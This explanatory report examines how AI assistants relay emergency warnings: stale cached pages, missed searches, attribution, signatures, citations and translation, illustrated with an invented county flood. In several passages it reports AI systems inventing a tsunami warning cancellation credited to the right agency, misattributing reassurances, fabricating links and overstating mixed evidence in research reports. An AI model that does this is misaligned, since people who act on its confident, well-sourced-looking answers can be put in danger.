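Fast updates don't help if the assistant never searches for them. In *BLINDTOCHANGE*, Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi (2026) tested whether AI agents that can run their own web searches discover recent changes that a request doesn't mention. They used Wikidata, a public database, to collect records of 2,078 deaths and 751 departures from office. All of these events happened between February and June 2026, after the models' training data ended. The researchers had a language model write direct and indirect questions about each one.

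The computer scientist Tony Hoare, for example, died on 5 March 2026. The direct question was whether he was alive. The indirect question was which veteran British computer scientists could write a new foreword for a book, and an answer that recommended Hoare was wrong.

A model might leave Hoare out by chance, so the researchers kept an indirect question only if the model had recommended the person all three times it was asked with search switched off. They tested eight models on up to 200 events of each type, at low and high reasoning effort. Most models ran both with their own company's search tool and with a shared one. The table gives the median drop in accuracy, in percentage points, from direct questions to indirect ones.

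| | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, company's own search tool | 40.5 | 27.5 |
| Deaths, shared search tool | 42.5 | 21.8 |
| Departures from office, company's own search tool | 18.7 | 15.0 |
| Departures from office, shared search tool | 13.0 | 8.2 |

The models could find the facts, since at high effort almost all of them answered at least 96.5% of the direct questions about deaths correctly. They failed on the indirect questions mostly because they didn't check. In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and effort that Phukan and colleagues analysed, at least three-quarters of the failures on deaths involved no search that could have revealed the death. Claude Opus 4.7, with the shared tool and low effort, ran no search for 68% of these questions. When it searched at least twice, it was right 79% of the time.

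The shared tool came with instructions to search before answering anything time-sensitive, but these were not enough. More reasoning effort helped a great deal, mainly because the models then searched more. GPT-5.4's score on the indirect questions about deaths rose from 35.5% to 94.5%, though Kimi K2.6 did not improve.

People planning an evening are more likely to ask an indirect question, such as "What's the quickest way to my sister's house by the river?", than a direct one, such as "Is the flood warning still on?" Nobody has run the experiment with warnings. Models may do better with warnings than they did in the original experiment, since weather changes often and models checked for departures from office, which are routine, more readily than for deaths. They may also do worse, since nothing about a request for directions suggests a flood.

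Phukan and colleagues argue that an agent should weigh both how likely a fact is to have changed and how much the answer depends on it. Flood warnings are rare, but one can mean that the quickest road is the most dangerous, so the agent has a strong reason to check for them.

### The northern resident at 16:50

In the invented flood, the county cancelled its warning for the northern half at 16:00 and reinstated it at 16:40. Suppose its web page changed at the same times. At 16:05 somebody asked an assistant about the page, and the tool saved a copy. Nobody asked again until 16:50, when a resident of the northern half asked whether the warning was still on. If the assistants behaved as the services did in the tests, they would answer as follows.

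| Service | Answer at 16:50 | How long the cancellation could persist |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Could be either. The copy ran out at about 16:35, so the tool fetches the new page, but the answer may still quote the old one | Perhaps only until the next question |
| xAI | Cancelled | Until some time the next day |
| Anthropic | Cancelled, unless the tool obeys a "no-store" instruction on the page | More than three days |
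| Google | In force, if the tool fetches the page live | Unknown, if it reads the page from its index |

The three-day figure comes from a further test, in which Anthropic's service kept every copy of an ordinary web page for longer than that.

The result for OpenAI depends on when it last copied the page. If another resident had asked at 16:39, the copy made then would have been used until about 17:09, and the person asking at 16:50 would almost certainly have been told that the warning was cancelled. At least for OpenAI and xAI, frequent questions don't make a copy last longer, so heavy demand for a page doesn't make the answers more out of date.

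For xAI and Anthropic, the delay outlasts the warning, so their answer that no warning is in force would become right again only because the warning expired at 20:00.

### People who already have an answer

Even an assistant with no delay would leave some people with outdated information. A northern resident who asked at 16:20 was correctly told that the warning was not in force there. The answer became wrong at 16:40, after she had closed the app, so no later refresh of the page will correct what she believes.

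This group can be large. Suppose 50 different people in the north ask an assistant every minute. Between 16:00 and 16:40, it tells 2,000 people that the warning is not in force. If it then picks up the reinstatement 30 minutes late, it misleads another 1,500, and if it takes until 20:00, it misleads another 10,000. Removing the delay would help only these later askers. The numbers are illustrative, but with a delay as short as OpenAI's, most of the people relying on outdated information at 17:10 could be people who got an answer that was correct when they asked.

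The county's second phone alert would reach many of the 2,000 people, but not a woman in another state who asked the assistant for her father and then told him over the phone that he could go home. A complete retraction has to reach everyone who received the earlier message, and the company that runs the assistant may be the only one that knows who they are.

### Remedies

The most effective change is to connect assistants directly to official alert feeds. A feed includes the expiry time and the links between messages, which web pages often lack. In Fadurudeen's tests, the model stopped giving outright false reassurance once it had alert data. But the assistant has to pass the whole message to the model. Fadurudeen's assistant passed only the alert's type, severity, urgency, area and headline. It omitted the full description and the official instructions, where an agency would explain that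 people should stay away even though a warning has ended.

Feeds cost money to connect and maintain, and no single feed covers every hazard. They also raise a privacy concern because the assistant has to know where the user is. A company can largely address this by downloading all active alerts for a state and matching them to the user's location on the phone, so the location never leaves the device.

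Companies could also put an expiry time on each answer, such as "The county's page showed no warning for the north at 16:05. Check again before you travel." This would cost almost nothing, and the wording needs no personal data. A reminder to check again could run on the phone. The expiry time is hard to choose. The warning's own expiry, 20:00, is not a reliable guide, since the county reversed itself after 40 minutes. A very short limit would tell people to check so often that they ignored it. The time shown must also be when the page was copied, rather than when the answer was given, and developers who use OpenAI's or xAI's tools may be unable to find that out.

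Fetching a fresh copy of the source before every answer about safety would remove most of the delay. Developers can already make Anthropic's tool do this by turning off its stored copies. Anthropic's *網頁擷取工具*, a later Chinese-language edition of its guide, advises turning them off only when a user asks for fresh content or the source changes quickly, because doing so slows the answer. A page of flood warnings changes quickly enough to qualify. Anthropic estimates that an average web page uses about 2,500 tokens, the units of text developers pay for, and it charges nothing extra for the fetch.

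The county bears the greater burden. At 50 questions a minute, checking its website for each one would generate at least 50 requests a minute, or about 300 from a tool like xAI's, which typically sent six per question. Websites can tell visitors to wait before trying again, but none of the services that Chen and colleagues tested waited. The extra traffic could bring down a small county's website, and some of the tools would then store the error for hours. It would be better for each company to reuse a copy of an emergency page across questions and replace it every minute. This would limit the delay to about a minute and the load to one request a minute from each company.

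Fresh checks pose little privacy risk, because the request comes from the company's servers and need not identify the user. Two technical problems are harder to solve. A fresh fetch is useless if the model still answers from the old copy, as OpenAI's often did. The assistant must also recognise that a question about a drive involves safety.

A correction would help the woman who asked at 16:20 only if the assistant sent it to people who had already asked. The assistant would need to keep a record of what it told her and message her when the county reinstated the warning. Companies would have to build and staff this system, and a mistaken notice would be a new false alarm. The notices also would not help anyone without an account or with notifications switched off.

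The privacy objection is strongest here because the company would hold a list of who was frightened, where and when. Advertisers, police or an abusive partner with access to the account might want that list.

Asking users first would meet much of this objection. After telling someone that a warning is not in force, the assistant could offer to notify them if that changes before the end of the day, then delete the record. The phone could store the area and check the feed itself every few minutes, though this would use some battery and data. The company could limit the offer to people who were told they are safe, because someone who wrongly believes a warning is still in force loses much less. Even then, the woman in another state would have to accept the offer and call her father again.

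## Naming the source and rewording the message

The woman who phoned her father to say "They've lifted the flood warning" could also have told him that the county's emergency office lifted it for the northern half at 16:00. He would then have known whom to call to check the news, whether his house was in the area and how old the news was. An assistant can give these details whenever it answers a question about a warning, but they help only if they are correct. An assistant that names the right office can still garble what the office wrote.

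### What good attribution contains

Source attribution means stating who issued a message, when, for which area and until when. Because an AI intermediary works from copies, it should also say when it last checked and link to the original. The table shows these details for a southern resident who asks about the flood warning at 16:20.

| Detail | In the flood example | Mistake it can expose |
|---|---|---|
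| Issuer | County Emergency Office | An all-clear from someone with no authority to give one |
| Issue time | 16:00 | An old message passed on as new |
| Area | Southern half of the county | A cancellation meant for somewhere else |
| Expiry | 20:00 | A warning that has already lapsed |
| Last check | 16:19 | A stale copy |
| Link | The county's notice | A misreading by the assistant |

Everything except the link fits in one line: "County Emergency Office, issued 16:00, southern half, until 20:00, checked 16:19." A voice assistant can read that aloud in a few seconds and send the link to the user's phone.

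The issuer is the body that made the decision, which may not be the publisher of the page the assistant read. If the assistant learned of a county's cancellation from a local newspaper, it should name both the county and the newspaper and say that it has not seen the county's notice. The time of the last check is when the tool copied the page.

### Proof that the message is genuine

Attribution is a claim about who sent a message, and authentication is proof of it.

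The usual proof of an alert's source is a digital signature. The sender's software calculates a short code from the text of the alert and signs it with a key that only the sender holds. The receiver's software checks the signature against the text, using a matching public key. If anyone has changed a single character, or signed with a different key, the check fails. A certificate from an organisation that the receiver already trusts links the public key to a named agency.

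Alerting agencies were slow to adopt digital signatures. Slides from 2008 on the website of the UN's weather agency, WMO, describe signatures as an optional part of the Common Alerting Protocol that agencies generally did not use. When OASIS approved version 1.2 of the protocol, it advertised support for signatures as an improvement.

In the United States, FEMA sends a new alerting organisation a certificate along with its signed agreement, and the organisation needs the certificate to set up its alert software. It still cannot warn the public until a state official or tribal leader has signed its application and FEMA has switched on permissions for particular kinds of alert. The FCC also requires broadcasters to set their equipment to reject any CAP alert with an invalid signature, according to TV Technology's *Digital Alert Systems Updates Expiring IPAWS Certification*. If a station forgets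 to replace an expired certificate, its equipment may therefore ignore genuine alerts.

An assistant that reads signed alerts can be less rigid. If a warning's signature fails verification, the assistant can still pass the warning on and mention that it could not confirm the sender, but if a cancellation fails the same check, it should treat the warning as still in force.

A signature shows who sent a message, but not whether the message is correct. Hawaii's false missile alert, for example, came from an authorised sender. A signature also covers only the exact text that was signed. If an assistant rewords a notice, the signature doesn't cover the new wording, even though the user still sees it under an official name.

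Beaty proposes that authorities announce every all-clear as deliberately as the warning, with signed content and consistent branding that people learn to recognise. Signed content would help because software can check the signature. Branding is a weaker safeguard because a forger can copy a logo, and the copy is more useful to the forger when people know the logo well.

### Why a named source can mislead

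When Grok invented a cancellation in July 2025, it credited the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center, which was the right body, and gave an exact time and a plausible reason. The message looked well sourced, and a user who knew how tsunami warnings work had more reason to believe it than one who didn't.

Experiments suggest that most people respond to sources in this way. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, showed people a commercial chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations, some relevant and some random. People trusted the answers more when they had citations, even random ones. Those who checked the citations trusted the answers less, though this may be partly because people who already have doubts are more likely to check.

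Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, describe another large experiment that also found that links raised trust even when they were wrong or invented. The effect was stronger among people with less education. In their own data on Google's AI answers, references appeared 92% of the time on most subjects but only 50% on Covid. Leaving out the source avoids giving an answer false credibility, but the user then has no way to check it.

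### How often the citations are wrong

The broadest test is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their journalists judged 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them, and a significant problem with sources in 31%. Gemini had sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, ChatGPT in 24%, and Copilot and Perplexity in 15% each.

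Several of the errors would be dangerous in an emergency. Gemini credited "BBC News and other health authorities" with the view that bird flu posed very little risk to people. The BBC reports what health authorities conclude but is not one itself, so Gemini attributed a reassurance about a hazard to an organization with no authority to give it. Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's site about whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, and concluded that according to the broadcaster he had not. If an assistant reasoned this way after finding nothing about a hazard on a county's website, it would report that the county had given an all-clear.

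Some assistants also invented links to the broadcasters' own sites. Norway's NRK worried that readers would think it had quietly removed articles. A dead link to a county's flood warning could be worse, because readers might think the county had withdrawn the warning.

The prompts in this study asked the assistants to use the broadcaster's material where possible, and the EBU and BBC suspect that this led Gemini to name broadcasters it hadn't used. The judges were also rating how the assistants treated their own employers' work. The assistants were improving, and on the BBC's questions the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% in the first round of research to 37% in this one.

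In later tests, newer models still often cited pages that did not support their claims. For *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write cited reports on 130 research questions. They then opened every cited page and had a language model compare it with the claim. Among the leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right subject, but the cited pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims, depending on the model.

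As the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. A question about a flood warning needs only a few searches, so the figures near 80% are the better guide, but they still mean that about one claim in five was unsupported.

Onweller and colleagues scored strictly. They applied each link to all the unlinked sentences before it in the same passage, and counted a claim as unsupported if the judge was uncertain. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites another benchmark, in which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's research tool to 94% for Claude with search. The rate for emergency questions is unknown and could easily lie outside both ranges.

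An answer can also be right while its sources fail to support it. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes the start-up's test of Google's search summaries. About 91% of 1,609 summaries contained the right answer, but only 39% were both right and fully supported by the pages they cited. On 158 questions that Oumi ran with two generations of Google's model, the newer one was right more often (94% against 89%) but fully supported less often (38% against 52%). Oumi sells the kind of technology it used to judge the summaries, and it compared each summary only with the passages Google had linked to, so other parts of those pages may support some claims it counted as unsupported. Google objected that the questions were unlike real searches and that some of the reference answers were wrong. If the trend is real, summaries are becoming more accurate but harder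 to check.

A link to the correct official source can make a small error very hard to notice. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) describes an AI report that said the UK's competition regulator had closed an investigation into Amazon in February 2024. The report linked to the government's page on the case, which gives the closing date as 3 November. An assistant could make the same kind of mistake about when a flood warning ends, and a link to the county's website below the answer would make the wrong time look official.

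### Who opens the link

Few people would catch that mistake, because they rarely click the links in an AI summary. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. When a Google results page had an AI summary, people clicked a link in the summary in 1% of visits. They stopped browsing after 26% of those visits, compared with 16% when there was no summary.

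Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that 26% of ChatGPT users in a UK survey, run by Ipsos for a publishers' association, said they would open at least one link to a news outlet. About a third of people felt no need to click when they completely trusted the source. An assistant that names the county's emergency office may therefore discourage people from reading the county's notice.

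Someone deciding whether to drive home through a flood has more reason to check an answer than someone looking up an actor's age, but nobody has measured how often people in the first situation check. Even if the rate were 20 times what Pew found, four people in five would act on the answer alone. The most important details therefore belong in the answer itself. Aral and colleagues recommend linking every claim to the exact passage behind it. For a short safety notice, an assistant can print the passage as well.

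### Relaying the official text unchanged

One policy is for assistants to copy the official notice and never paraphrase it. County officials had the river readings when they wrote the notice, and they included "for the northern half" deliberately. Copying the notice keeps that phrase and lets anyone check the text against the original. Neighbours who ask separately can compare what they received, because the wording is the same, and a later correction can refer to a message that everyone recognises.

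Evidence about paraphrase supports this. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) measured how often AI research reports turn mixed evidence into a firmer conclusion than it warrants, which the paper calls smoothing. It tested seven systems on four sets of questions. A language model scored each conclusion from 1 to 5, where 3 or more meant the conclusion was materially too strong.

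About a quarter of GPT-5.6 Sol's conclusions reached that level, compared with roughly half of Claude Opus 5.5's and 85% to 93% of Gemini Deep Research's. GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited.

These reports condensed many documents that often disagreed. A flood notice is a few sentences from one office, so an AI system relaying it will probably smooth over caveats much less often. The news chatbots that Suzgun and colleagues tested seldom dropped a qualifier. But even one dropped qualifier can send someone home too soon.

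Official text can mislead people even when it is relayed unchanged. Residents of Lahaina could have read the exact words "100% contained" and still misunderstood them. A southern resident who asks whether the flood warning is still on would receive a notice that opens with a cancellation, and would have to work out that the cancellation applies to someone else.

### Rewording it for the user

An assistant that knows where the user is can spare her that work. "Yes, the warning is still in force where you are" answers her question better than anything the county published, because the county was writing for both halves at once. The assistant can also replace jargon, put the instruction first and answer a follow-up question about a particular road.

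Language models can write competent warnings. *CrisiText* (Gonella, Campedelli and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, to write more than 100,000 messages about floods, fires, attacks and other emergencies, following published guidelines on tone and safety advice. Two experts in crisis communication reviewed 1,000 of the messages, found wrong advice in 5 and made minor edits to 38, such as changing "loud explosion" to "explosion". The model worked from a fixed description of each emergency, so the study did not test the harder tasks of checking whether a page is current and which county it covers.

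If an assistant writes a new answer for each person, an error rate of 0.5% would give about 50 of 10,000 users wrong advice. Each would get it in different words, and neither the county nor the company would know which 50 were affected. A mistake in the county's own notice could mislead all 10,000, but the county could correct it with one message.

A developer can remove much of the risk in rewording a notice by limiting which parts the model may change. The developer could have the places, times and instructions copied exactly and let the model write only the sentence that applies them to the user.

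### Referring the user to the authority

The third policy is to give only the name and number of the county's emergency office. This answer can't drop a qualifier or repeat an outdated page, and it leaves the question to the office with the authority to end the warning. If an assistant couldn't check for alerts, this is the only honest answer it can give.

Referring every question to the county would overwhelm its staff. If 50 people a minute asked an assistant about the flood and all of them phoned the county, the county would receive 3,000 calls an hour. Five staff spending two minutes on each call could answer 150 an hour.

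The policy also keeps warnings from people. An assistant that has read a flood warning for a user's street but answers only "contact the county" withholds information that could protect them.

### Translation as the test

All three policies are tolerable for people who read English well, because they can make up for the policies' faults by reading the notice themselves, but someone who can't read it depends entirely on the assistant.

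She may not be able to depend on the issuer for translations. FEMA's alert gateway does not translate, although a CAP message can carry the same alert in several languages if the authority supplies them. *Generative AI translations in high-stakes emergency messaging* (Ayvazyan, Hao and Pym, 2026) describes how the National Weather Service offered translations using AI from the company Lilt. Lilt spent two years building databases in Spanish and Chinese, and the Weather Service's website offered five languages. The system helped Spanish-speaking forecasters cut the time to translate a hurricane product from an hour to less than ten minutes.

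The service stopped translating on 9 April 2025, a little over a month after a presidential order made English the country's official language, but it told the researchers that it had paused the work "due to a contract lapse". During such a pause, a system that relays official text unchanged gives a Spanish speaker a warning in English. She will probably paste it into a translation app, which rewords the message anyway, without the issue time, the link or any check by a person.

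Ayvazyan and colleagues tested how useful that translation might be. In October 2024 they had ChatGPT-4o translate the Australian state of Victoria's earthquake instructions into Chinese and Spanish. They kept the passages that looked faulty, cut much of the rest, and showed the shortened translations to 62 Chinese-speaking and 55 Spanish-speaking university students, who answered questions about the instructions.

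| Instruction in English | Problem in translation | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| "Drop to the ground" | The Chinese could mean lying face down, which is dangerous | 48% |
| "Do not use a doorway" | The Spanish said "door", so some thought they should not open one | 44% |
| "Do not use a doorway" | The Chinese left out the door frame | 66% |
| "Proceed cautiously" once the shaking stops | Most Spanish readers thought only that they should stay cautious, not drive on | 25% |
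| Find "cover" | The Chinese used a military term, but the context made it clear | 94% |

The researchers then asked ChatGPT to list the features of good warnings in each language and revise its translations. This fixed the doorway error in the Spanish version but left the Chinese translation of "drop" unchanged. By April 2025, the ordinary translation got the doorway right without a special prompt, and current models are much newer.

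These percentages overstate the problem because the researchers deliberately put many doubtful passages in the text. They also didn't test a professional human translation for comparison. "Drop, cover and hold on" is vague in English too, and the researchers conclude that agencies should write clearer originals. The same advice applies to all-clears, since a literal translation of "lift a warning" could suggest raising the warning instead of ending it.

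Ayvazyan and colleagues want a person to revise every translation, to catch errors and to be accountable for the result. But revisers can miss errors, as the students in their study did. Only 13% of the Spanish speakers changed the faulty word for "doorway" when they edited the translations with the English in front of them. Among the Chinese speakers, 44% judged ChatGPT's revised doorway instruction better than their own, even though ChatGPT's was still ambiguous. The researchers suspect its fluency hid the problem. Professional translators would presumably do better than students, but they would also be working faster.

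Court, Downing and Elsner (2026), in *LLMs in the Real World*, describe what can happen without such checks. A 911 centre in central Ohio had begun using AI to translate text messages from the public, with a system advertised as supporting 55 languages. Court and Downing visited in September 2025 with two colleagues who tried texting in their own languages, and both had problems. For Arabic, the system was meant to handle only Modern Standard Arabic, which people rarely use in text messages. It recognised Nepali only in the Devanagari script, but most local Nepali speakers text in Latin letters, and one of the visitors did not know how to use a Devanagari keyboard.

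The centre's staff had received no evaluation data from their supplier, and no human translator reviewed the output, even afterwards. The system gave people no notice that a machine was translating their messages and did not show them the translation, so they could not spot a mistake.

This was a visit to one centre, not a measurement. The system there mainly handled calls for help, whereas an assistant relays warnings, but errors could do as much harm in either. Court and colleagues also object to judging machine translation against no translation. US law requires emergency services to provide language access, and this centre already had human interpreters for voice calls, who assisted with about 4,000 of its 670,000 calls in 2024.

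The third policy works for someone who speaks little English only if the number she calls has interpreters and somebody answers. A small county's emergency office may have neither the interpreters nor the staff. Unchanged English text serves her worst of the three policies because she can't use it. A machine translation will sometimes be wrong, but she at least learns that there is a flood warning and when it ends.

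The assistant should therefore translate for her, with safeguards. It should tell her that a machine made the translation, leave times and place names as the county wrote them, and print the English notice underneath so that a neighbour or relative can compare the two. Agencies can reduce the risk further with a method that Ayvazyan and colleagues developed in earlier work. The agency writes standard sentences before any emergency, has people translate and check them, and fills in only the details on the day. A sentence such as "The flood warning for [place] remains in force until [time]" would cover much of what people ask.

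While a warning is in force, English speakers should also get a short answer in plain words with the official text below it. Once the warning has ended, the assistant should quote the issuer rather than paraphrase, because losing a qualifier does the most harm in an all-clear. If the assistant has been unable to check the warning's status, it should refer the user to the issuing authority.

### The southern resident's answer at 16:20

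Suppose the county's 16:00 notice reads: "We have cancelled the flood warning for the northern half of the county. The warning for the southern half remains in force until 20:00. In the south, keep off riverside roads and be ready to move to higher ground." At 16:20 a resident of the south asks whether the flood warning is still on.

An assistant that relays the text unchanged would answer:

"The County Emergency Office issued this notice at 16:00: 'We have cancelled the flood warning for the northern half of the county. The warning for the southern half remains in force until 20:00. In the south, keep off riverside roads and be ready to move to higher ground.' I last checked the county's page at 16:19."

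A link to the notice would follow. Everything she needs is there, but a hurried reader may stop at the first sentence.

An assistant that rewords the notice would answer:

"Yes. The flood warning is still in force in the southern half of the county, where you are, until 20:00. Keep off riverside roads and be ready to move to higher ground. The county has cancelled the warning for the northern half only. This is my summary of the County Emergency Office's 16:00 notice, which I last checked at 16:19."

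She should get this answer with the notice and its link underneath. If she had asked in Spanish, the summary would be in Spanish, marked as a machine translation, and the notice would stay in English.

An assistant that only refers people to the authority would answer:

"The County Emergency Office can tell you whether the flood warning is still in force. Please call the office or check its alerts page."

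The answer would then give the office's number and a link. It would be accurate, but it wouldn't tell her what to do if the line is busy. Adding "until you get through, act as though the warning is still in force" would fix that but break the policy.
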